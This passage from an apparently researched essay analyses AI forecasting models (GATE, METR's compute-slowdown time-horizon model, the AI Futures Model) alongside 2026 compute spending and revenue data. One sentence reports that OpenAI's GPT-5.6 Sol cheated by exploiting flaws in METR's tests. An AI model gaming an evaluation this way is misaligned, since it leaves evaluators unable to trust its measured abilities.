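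Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is far more critical in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*. He considers GATE's treatment of software research and superhuman AI "fatal" because it effectively ignores systems that work faster or better than people. He ran the website's 95th-percentile scenario and found it much less aggressive than his own median forecast. Greenblatt spent only about three hours on the review and was unsure whether other settings could fix the problem.

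His criticism matters for the role of money. Research in GATE depends on spending, so AI speeds it up only by making the world richer. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by something like 1,000%. If AI can accelerate software research without such growth, GATE exaggerates how much the arrival date depends on investment. Greenblatt also notes that the model leaves out the compute used for experiments, although he thinks developers use more compute for research than for training or for serving customers. This omission makes GATE understate the dependence on investment, since a shortage of chips would slow research as well as training.

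Golub sees another significant limitation in GATE's assumption that the degree to which human and AI work complement each other is fixed, when in practice it will change as AI improves. He thinks modelling this change could significantly alter GATE's predictions, including how automation unfolds. In GATE's equations, however, the change would affect growth, and so the money available for AI, but not the compute needed to automate a task. It therefore probably matters less for the predicted dates than Greenblatt's objections do.

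Epoch AI acknowledges many of the model's faults. *GATE* calls the immediate allocation of 20% of world output to AI (24% in the later essay) unrealistic, and attributes such results to the assumption that AI can replace workers in every task, even without robots. The model also leaves out technological progress outside AI, which would speed up growth. Epoch AI expects the model to predict poorly near and after full automation, and asks readers to treat the results as qualitative, not as its forecasts.

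### Can GATE represent a panic or a mania?

Even rational investors can panic. For example, a lender may withdraw money from a sound company because other lenders might do so first. This kind of panic requires many investors who watch one another, so it can't occur in GATE, which has a single decision-maker with no debts, share price or rival bidders.

GATE's uncertainty setting cannot produce a mania or a crash caused by disappointment. The highest limit on automation that investors consider possible is always the true one, and as AI advances, they rule out the lower limits and become more confident. They therefore never expect more automation than AI eventually delivers, and never discover that AI is less useful than they had hoped.

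Other settings are poor substitutes for a crash. Raising the discount rate from 5% to 7% would represent a more impatient society, but the change would last for the entire simulation rather than a two-year crisis. A user could start a run with fewer chips, as if a crash had just ended, but the planner would then rebuild at the optimal pace because the model leaves out lenders whose caution could slow the recovery.

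Benzell proposes letting users enter the share of output that the world saves and invests. In his view, the household welfare part of the model only determines that share, and does so in an unrealistic and confusing way. He adds that governments can change that share by running deficits, and Fradkin gives a Manhattan Project for AI as an example. Letting users set the share would bring GATE closer to the older models, in which the forecaster chooses the spending path.

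Using Golub's taxes and subsidies could keep more of the original design. A temporary tax on AI investment could represent a credit crisis, and a subsidy could represent a government programme. However, a planner who knew the dates in advance would buy chips before the tax began or delay purchases until the subsidy arrived. To make either event a surprise, the user would have to solve the model without the tax or subsidy, then add it in the year of the shock and solve again from there.

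## Why spending growth might slow: lead times, revenue and investor confidence

None of the models so far predicts a slump, so a forecaster who wants to test a slowdown has to take its size and date from elsewhere. Most of these numbers come from two arguments. The first is that large computing projects take too long to build for spending to keep growing at its present rate. The second is that investors will stop paying for larger projects unless AI earns far more than it does now.

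### Longer lead times

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho made the first argument in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI. They define lead time as the time between planning a new AI model and deploying it. A developer can rent a few hundred chips within days, but one that needs millions has to wait for data centres, power plants and eventually chip factories to be built.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time (years) |
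|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Their best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year.

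Edelman and Ho expect investors to expand perhaps tenfold at a time, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to continue. As lead times lengthen, investors have to wait longer for that evidence. Long lead times would matter less if investors ordered a thousandfold expansion all at once, but Edelman and Ho think they won't, because the returns are so uncertain and a mistake on that scale would be extremely expensive. When Sam Altman of OpenAI tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

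In mid-2025 OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2× a year (0.34 OOM). On that trend it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Edelman and Ho put the date at around 2035 once they allow for lead times. A simple formula reproduces their result. Suppose that an expansion that used to take one year takes 1 + *x* years once compute has grown by *x* OOM. Growing by *x* OOM then takes

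$$t = \frac{x}{g} + \frac{x^2}{2g}$$

The first term is the old trend and the second is the delay. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is an increase of 1.8 orders of magnitude, which gives a delay of 4.9 years. The result depends heavily on the estimated lead times. Edelman and Ho concede that a tenfold increase might add only four months, which would reduce the delay to 1.6 years.

This slowdown in spending would delay advanced AI much less than it would delay the trillion-dollar cluster. In the running example, where the gap is 5 OOM, the milestone would arrive only about ten months late, because chips and algorithms would keep improving. The largest training runs might also keep growing as fast at first. Edelman and Ho expected that developers could keep increasing training compute 5× a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips, although that would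 leave fewer chips for experiments.

Lead times can also shrink. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have funding. Investors might not need to wait for revenue if a model's benchmark results became a good predictor of it.

### A limit on funding

Vladimir Nesov made the second argument in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), starting from the cost of the computers that train the largest models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. The data centre it planned to use in Abilene, Texas, in 2026 would have about 160 times the computing power of that system, which implies growth of 3.55× a year. Computing power per dollar was improving by only about 1.4× a year, so most of the growth came from higher spending.

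The Abilene system would cost $22–28 billion. With costs growing 2.35× a year, its successor would cost $140 billion in 2028, and the next one $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers $140 billion borderline plausible but doubts that anyone will pay $770 billion unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. If funding then stayed flat, they would grow only 1.4× a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

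That date accounts for raw compute but not algorithmic progress. In the running example, a ceiling of $140 billion is 0.75 OOM above the cost of a $25 billion system. This ceiling delays the milestone by 1.8 years if algorithms improve independently of compute, and by 7.7 years if algorithmic progress follows compute.

Some readers of Nesov's essay expected a milder slowdown. One counted chips instead of dollars, and estimated that chip production would still grow 1.3× a year and chip efficiency 1.2×. Compute would then grow 1.56× a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years. Another reader expected Nvidia's profit margins to shrink, which would make data centres 30–60% cheaper. Nesov replied that even a 60% saving would shorten the 22 years by less than three.

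Epoch AI argued the opposite in *AI in 2030*, a report Google DeepMind commissioned. It expected training compute to keep growing 4–5× a year until 2030 and found no clear obstacle in data, chips or electricity. Companies' spending plans already supported the trend until 2028. Developers' revenue could justify the investment at each stage if it kept tripling each year. But Epoch AI called investment the largest uncertainty and listed investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

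Much of the dispute is about how quickly clusters become more expensive, and the two sides disagree less about investors than their conclusions suggest. Epoch AI expected the largest cluster of 2030 to cost about $200 billion. Nesov's trend reaches that cost in 2028, and he thinks funding might still be available then.

### Presets for weak and strong investment

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used such views to choose settings for its forecast of how many notable AI models will be trained with more than a given amount of compute. Some laws use thresholds of this kind to decide which models to regulate.

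| Preset | Largest cluster in 2030 | Assumption | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | First model above 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | AI disappoints, and developers finish current projects but don't expand further | 61 | 2029 |
| Median | $200 billion | Spending and revenue follow their trends | 235 | 2028 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | Investors expect widespread automation soon | 528 | 2027 |

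The presets also change how many models developers release and how many of those are near the frontier, so the model counts do not isolate the effect of spending. The last column is a better guide to that effect. Spending in 2030 differs by a factor of 33 across the presets, but the first model above 10²⁸ FLOP arrives only two years later in the conservative case than in the aggressive one. At the running example's growth rates, a milestone that the median path reaches in 2030 would come about 1.3 years later under the conservative preset and about eight months earlier under the aggressive one.

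Epoch AI based the presets on past trends, announced projects and forecasts by 13 of its staff. It then lowered the median from about $300 billion and the aggressive value from about $2 trillion because they implied too much demand for electricity. Even the reduced aggressive preset implies about 700 gigawatts for training alone, while most estimates of the total power available for AI in 2030 centre on 100 gigawatts. A shortage of electricity might therefore limit a boom before investors do.

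### What a crash would do to compute

Spending levels off in the conservative preset but never falls. If it did fall, the supply of compute would respond slowly, partly because companies sign contracts years ahead. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of company results, lists $924 billion in future purchase commitments for Google at the end of September 2026. These include energy and other supplies as well as computing equipment. Chips already sold also take time to enter service. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install them in early 2025, though only weeks by the end of the year.

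Chips already in use would keep running after a crash in spending. Suppose additions of computing power have been growing 2.5× a year, as they have since 2024. Spending on chips then changes suddenly and stays at its new level, while price-performance improves 1.4× a year. The table shows the world's stock of compute as a multiple of its size at the time of the crash.

| Spending on chips | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
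|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing as before | 2.5 | 6.3 | 15.6 |
| Stops growing | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Falls by half | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Falls by 90% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Even after a 90% fall in spending, the stock of computing power keeps growing, but after two years it is 0.7 orders of magnitude smaller than it would have been without the fall. This calculation assumes that no chips wear out. That is a fair approximation for a few years, because at this growth rate 84% of the computing power is less than two years old, and Google expects most of its servers to last six years.

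A crash would probably also make chips cheaper to rent. Rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks demand from Anthropic and OpenAI probably caused the rise. If that demand fell, owners would still rent out their chips at any price that covered electricity and upkeep. Developers with money left could then get more compute for each dollar.

Developers could also take a larger share of the world's AI chips. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers used the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). About 16 million were operating worldwide. If that total had stopped growing, OpenAI alone could still have expanded ninefold, but the five together could have expanded only 2.6-fold. They would have reached that limit in about eight months if they had all grown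 at OpenAI's recent rate of 4× a year. Taking a larger share can therefore protect one successful developer from a slump for much longer than it can protect all five.

AI developers sometimes rent compute from rivals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre. But if a crash began with the leading developers' own finances, they would struggle to rent more chips.

A downturn could hurt training more than the total stock of compute suggests. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes a downturn in which companies cut investment in training and concentrate on serving existing models cheaply. The effect on research would take time to appear. One commenter on Nesov's essay guessed, with low confidence, that algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its former rate if developers stopped adding compute and staff.

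### Spending in 2026

Spending has not slowed yet. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. Their combined planned spending for the year rose from about $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October. Wall Street analysts had expected much less in January, when their consensus forecast for the year's AI investment was about $485 billion, but by July they had raised it to about $730 billion (The Next Web, 2026).

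The supply of chips is growing quickly too. The computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters, according to Epoch AI's research page *AI scaling*. The record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since 2024, or 3.3× a year, close to the pace that Nesov doubted could continue beyond the decade. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in new capacity has slowed since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and could be a lull between generations of Nvidia chips.

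Developers' spending has grown faster than the lead-time argument implied. Under the formula above, OpenAI's compute would have grown about 2.0× in the year after mid-2025. But OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. These figures measure spending rather than the stock of compute, and higher rental prices account for some of the increase.

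Construction delays had a small effect on spending. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

Lenders have also been bolder than Edelman and Ho expected. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing chips and data centres for Anthropic, whose annualised revenue was under $9 billion when it announced the project. Much of the lending was in place before that revenue surged. Investors are releasing the money for chips in about 16 stages, which depend on equipment arriving rather than on proof that Anthropic can profit from it.

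The lenders wanted protection. Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the debt, most of which pays 5.75% interest. Lenders asked for 8.5% on a further $4.5 billion that has no guarantee and would be repaid after the rest. Google provides similar support for the data centres. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. But the guarantees could spread a crisis, because Broadcom and Google might have to cover Anthropic's debts just as demand for their own chips was falling.

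### Has AI earned enough to keep investors?

Nesov's argument depends on revenue, which has grown very fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. The two companies had optimistically projected $85 billion for 2027, according to The Information.

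With revenue on this scale, a $140 billion training system in 2028 looks much easier to finance than it did in 2025. Even if combined revenue only doubled each year, it would pass $770 billion in 2029. However, the developers must also pay to serve their customers out of this revenue. You and Bye warn that the surge may have come from a single advance in coding agents, AI systems that write software with little supervision. After ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 but only threefold the next year.

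OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its internal target, according to reports summarised by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, 80% more than it forecast in January, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). It lowered the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by early November.

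OpenAI's losses have not yet caused a funding crisis. A source told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If most of that is cash, it would cover about three years of losses at the current rate. OpenAI's longer-term plans are harder to finance. The software-industry blog SaaStr reports that OpenAI projected $121 billion of compute spending and an $85 billion loss for 2028.

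Investors have meanwhile backed OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, which earned about $17 billion in the third quarter, 1.7 times as much as OpenAI, according to Huxiu. Anthropic then raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). In early December those shares traded 45% above their offer price. If money and chips move from OpenAI to Anthropic, the largest training runs can keep growing even while OpenAI struggles. One company's problems therefore matter less for a forecast of when anyone will build advanced AI than for a forecast about that company.

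A wider loss of confidence would be more serious, and the cloud companies have become more vulnerable to it than when they relied more on earnings to pay for data centres. Their operating cash flow was growing about 23% a year, a third as fast as their capital spending, according to an Epoch AI analysis reported by The Decoder. By the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta were each spending more on capital projects than their operations brought in. Google's parent, Alphabet, had already raised $85 billion by selling shares. FactSet (2026) describes a broader move among the five largest cloud companies towards debt, share sales and leasing.

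Investors have been nervous at times. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, although slower growth in its search business was also a concern. On 4 December, after the reports about OpenAI's revenue, Nvidia's shares fell 8% and CoreWeave's fell 12%. A Senate hearing the day before had also unsettled Nvidia's investors.

Forecasts for 2027 still show rapid growth. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) extends the trend in the largest cloud companies' capital spending to $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. The research firm TrendForce covers nine companies, four of them Chinese, and expects them to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. TrendForce's figures imply that growth slows from 106% in 2026 to 60% in 2027. One year at the lower rate would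 delay the milestone in the running example by only five or six weeks.

The leading developers may find it harder to maintain their pace after that. Epoch AI calculates that once they have taken most of the world's AI compute, sustaining 4× annual growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending each year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If spending instead grew 60% a year and price-performance improved 1.4× a year, the developers' compute would grow only about 2.2× a year. This slowdown of 0.25 OOM a year is slightly larger than the one in the running example, where halving spending growth delayed the milestone by 1.1 years, and it would happen without a crash.

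## A slowdown in OpenAI's compute and METR's time horizon

The leading developers may soon have to expand their compute more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much this would delay AI that can complete long tasks. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of METR's time horizon. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, they estimated that AI would first complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029.

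That delay depends heavily on the assumption that compute, rather than the supply of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. Evidence from 2026 has weakened that assumption. Time horizons have also since grown about twice as fast as the trend the forecast started from.

### From compute to time horizon

METR measures time horizon on a large set of software tasks, at success rates of 50% and 80%. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months, or 3.3× a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's compute for research and training from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. The estimated compute grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, though converting dollars into FLOP required some guesswork about which chips OpenAI had used and what it had paid for them.

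The model has two equations. In the first, time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*:

$$Y = F(AC)$$

The second describes how experiment compute *E* improves algorithms:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

A larger *β* means that improvements become harder to find as algorithms get better, and *λ* measures how strongly progress responds to extra experiment compute. The equation has no term for human researchers.

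Dividing by *A* shows that algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate proportional to $A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$. More experiment compute raises that rate and past progress lowers it. If experiment compute grows steadily, the two effects come into balance when

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

where each *g* is a growth rate. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that half of the adjustment to this balance takes only months, so they ignore the transition.

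Let *γ* be the percentage increase in time horizon from 1% more training compute, with algorithms held fixed. Then

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A) = \gamma\left(g_C + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E\right)$$

If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, both grow at the same rate *g*, and

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

Time horizon therefore grows in proportion to compute as long as *γ* stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it was constant from 2019 to 2025, because time horizon and compute both grew steadily over those years. They assume it will stay constant.

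They estimate *γ* at 0.454 and use an earlier estimate of 0.95 for *λ/β*. With these values, increasing training compute tenfold without improving algorithms makes the time horizon 2.8 times its original length. If experiment compute also increases tenfold, the time horizon eventually reaches 7.7 times its original length.

Compute growth here includes improvements in price-performance, so halving spending growth has a smaller effect than halving compute growth. In the running example, halving spending growth lowers compute growth from 0.55 to 0.35 OOM a year and would slow time horizon growth by 36%. The formula describes steady growth, so it is not well suited to a sudden tenfold cut. The AI Futures Model can represent such a cut.

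### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether *γ* is constant by comparing models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and within Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. If *γ* is constant, time horizon plotted against compute on logarithmic scales should form a straight line, with the same slope in both families.

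The 30 data points come close to this pattern. One shared slope explains 90.6% of the variation that remains after each combination of model family and benchmark is given its own starting level. The time horizon rises less steeply for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same data, leaving the largest with too little for their size. Adjusting for this raises the figure to 94.9%.

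Most of these time horizons are estimated from scores on other benchmarks. The researchers measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, but less carefully than usual, and they recommend giving those measurements less weight. They consider the results broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive.

A bigger limitation is that the test covers only the link between training compute and time horizon. It provides no evidence that experiment compute determines how fast algorithms improve, a link that accounts for about half the effect in the final formula. Historical trends cannot settle whether it does, because OpenAI's staff, compute and model abilities all grew together.

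The same slope gives an estimate of about 3.5× a year for algorithmic progress, the growth in time horizon that training compute alone does not explain. The 95% interval runs from 2× to 37×, which includes Ho's best guess of 10×.

### Why harder milestones slip further

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030 in their forecast, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that price-performance would keep improving at its past rate and that compute after 2030 would grow at the 2029–2030 rate. On these projections, compute grows at close to its old pace until about 2028 and then slows.

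| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |

A milestone that arrives before the slowdown isn't delayed at all. Suppose that at time $t_0$ the growth of time horizon falls to a fraction *f* of its old rate. A milestone that the old trend would have reached at time *T* is late by

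$$\text{delay} = (T-t_0)\left(\frac{1}{f}-1\right)$$

If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 slips by one year, and one due at the start of 2032 slips by four. Milestones for longer tasks are due later, and so are those for higher reliability, because a model's 80% time horizon is always shorter than its 50% time horizon.

The forecast's published delays imply that the time horizon doubles about every 19 months between one-week and one-month tasks, instead of every seven. Getting from one to the other takes about two doublings, or 14 months on the old trend. The forecast delays the one-month milestone by two years more than the one-week milestone, which stretches those 14 months to a little over three years.

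Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as mainly illustrative. They also released a website where users can enter their own path for compute, in dollars or FLOP, and see the implied time horizon, which makes it easy to test a boom or a gradual slump.

### Adding labour and diminishing returns

One robustness check adds human researchers, whose labour *L* has a weight *α* in research:

$$g_Y = \gamma\left[g_C + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\Big((1-\alpha)\,g_E + \alpha\,g_L\Big)\right]$$

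Whitfill and colleagues put *α* at about 0.67 for OpenAI, which gives labour twice the weight of experiment compute. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6× a year. If hiring continues at that rate while compute growth halves, the growth of time horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute. A funding crisis would probably slow hiring too, which would bring the figure back towards 50%.

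Another check allows for diminishing returns to training compute, which the flattening among the largest models might indicate. A curve that flattens as compute grows explains 97.2% of the variation, slightly more than the straight line. With this curve, the slowdown delays the one-week milestone by seven years instead of two, because every milestone requires more compute and more of the growth in compute has to happen after the slowdown begins.

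The five-year gap between those two delays is probably a fairer measure of the model's uncertainty than the single date of 2033. But the evidence for the curve is weak, because the curve fits the same 30 points only a little better even with an extra adjustable parameter. If returns to compute increase instead, the original delays are too long.

### Does compute limit research?

Whitfill and colleagues left labour out of the main model partly to simplify the mathematics. They acknowledge that the choice is contestable and that it rules out a software-only intelligence explosion. Their forecast applies only until such an explosion begins, if one does.

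Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that labour matters more than the main model allows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

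If that is right, AI labour can speed up research by more than compute growth alone would. Outsiders can't check the finding properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR also cautions that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment that gives more direct evidence about labour. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This 1.8-fold speed-up shows that better AI saves researchers' time on a well-defined task. It is weaker evidence about the whole research process, because researchers may spend the time they save waiting for large experiments.

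OpenAI's experience supports a more limited speed-up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that researchers write code faster and run more experiments, but the company expects overall progress to lag behind those measures because research has many potential bottlenecks. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. AI labour therefore also needs a lot of compute, and a developer short of chips could run fewer agents.

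Suppose AI agents make effective research labour grow fivefold a year instead of 1.6-fold, while compute grows 3.3-fold. In the version of the model that includes labour, halving compute growth then slows the growth of time horizon by only about 30%. This assumes that the supply of AI labour does not shrink with the compute budget. If it does, the slowdown is larger.

The same equation gives a condition for a software-only explosion, in which algorithmic progress accelerates without any growth in compute. With *α* at 0.67 and *λ/β* at 0.95, this happens only if each tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency multiplies effective labour by more than about 37. Running ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips wouldn't be enough. But better algorithms also make each AI researcher more capable, and nobody knows how many extra researchers that is worth. The equation may also overstate how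 easily labour can substitute for experiments.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra, who created Bio Anchors and now works at METR, had no part in the Anthropic assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. A doubling of the pace of progress is consistent with an intelligence explosion, but also with a one-time gain from automating the easier parts of research. So far, the evidence against a model with no role for labour is clearer than the evidence for an explosion.

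### Time horizons in 2026

The slowdown is projected to begin around 2028, so it cannot be tested directly against data from 2026, but the trend behind the forecast can be. In a January update with a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found that time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 but every 131 days since 2023.

By November the time horizon was growing even faster. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of 3.6 months and reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

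METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, which it added in August 2025, a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. If time horizons had doubled every seven months from there, they would have reached 40 hours around the start of 2028. The slowdown in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast would have delayed this to about 2030, but time horizons reached 40 hours in 2026.

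Even forecasters who expected faster growth were too cautious. In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a working week at about the 80th percentile. By March, after METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra thought the median was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

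Faster growth in compute explains only part of this. OpenAI's spending on compute roughly tripled in 2026. With price-performance improving by 0.17 OOM a year, its compute grew by about 0.65 OOM, compared with 0.52 on the old trend. Time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months, grows by 1.0 OOM a year. If time horizon and compute still grew at the same rate, the extra compute would account for about a quarter of the acceleration, or about half if price-performance doubled over the year, as it has recently. AI's help with research could explain some of the rest, and so could reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards successful attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

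Long time horizons are hard to measure precisely. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. In a review of its statistical choices, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives lowered recent 50% time horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% time horizons by up to 100%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests, so often that its result depended heavily on how METR (2026) treated those attempts.

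The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the present pace an error that large would change a milestone's forecast date by only about four months.

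A more serious objection, from Naam (2026) in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. At 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported for its internal research tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which take 18 months at the present pace or three years at the old one. Naam adds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations.

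METR's own results support part of this criticism. When it asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Milestones that require this kind of judgement may be much further away, and a slowdown in compute would delay them more.

On METR's measure, though, a one-month time horizon is only about two doublings away. At the present pace it would arrive in mid-2027. If growth halved now, it would arrive about seven months later, compared with a four-year delay in the original forecast.

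### OpenAI's newer spending plans

OpenAI's projections have also changed a great deal. Fortune (2025) pointed out in November that the company's financial projections predated its latest computing deals. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it was targeting about $600 billion in compute spending through 2030. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported that this target had risen by a quarter in July. A July presentation put the total at $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). That figure covers infrastructure as well as computing power, so some of the increase may come from a broader definition.

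Larger totals don't necessarily mean faster growth. The table shows how fast spending would have to grow from about $50 billion in 2026, at a constant rate, to reach each total by the end of 2030. It then uses the proportionality rule, again with price-performance improving by 0.17 OOM a year. The last two columns use different starting points: the old trend, when compute grew 0.52 OOM a year and time horizon doubled every seven months, and the 2026 pace, when compute grew 0.65 OOM a year and time horizon doubled every 3.6 months.

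| Planned spending, 2026–2030 | Annual growth in spending | Doubling time from the old trend | Doubling time from the 2026 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | 1.45× | 10.8 months | 7.0 months |
| $750 billion | 1.57× | 9.8 months | 6.3 months |
| $856 billion | 1.65× | 9.3 months | 6.0 months |

All three plans imply a sharp slowdown from the threefold increase in 2026, so Whitfill and colleagues were probably right to expect one. The slowdown is milder than in their forecast, where each doubling eventually takes about 19 months. But the plans' growth rates are averages, and growth could be fast at first and slow later. The totals also include compute for serving customers, which their model leaves out. If customers take a growing share, research compute will grow more slowly than the totals in the table.

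An analyst at the investment firm Bernstein added up OpenAI's disclosed contracts and reached a lower estimate of $614 billion by 2030, with annual spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031 (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). If spending then stayed level, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance improved. Time horizon would double every 21 months under the old relationship, or about every 13 or 14 months under the 2026 one.

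Even so, the later start of the slowdown and the progress already made make a delay as long as the original one unlikely. If growth slowed immediately to the rates in the table, METR's one-month milestone would arrive between late 2027 and late 2028, about five years before the forecast's date of 2033.

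## The AI Futures Model: slower compute growth and a tenfold cut

Unlike METR's compute-slowdown model, the AI Futures Model accounts for AI's contribution to its own development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released the model in December 2025 to replace the one behind *AI 2027*, its scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence in a single year. The new model's main milestones are full coding automation, when AI could replace a leading company's entire coding staff, and the superhuman AI researcher, which would make the company's human researchers obsolete too.

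Investment in the model is exogenous. The forecasters enter the leading company's compute and human labour for each year, and AI's later earnings do not change those figures. They expect the growth of both to slow, but this has moved their forecast dates much less than their changing views on how much AI speeds up research. A sudden, lasting loss of compute would have a larger effect than this gradual slowdown.

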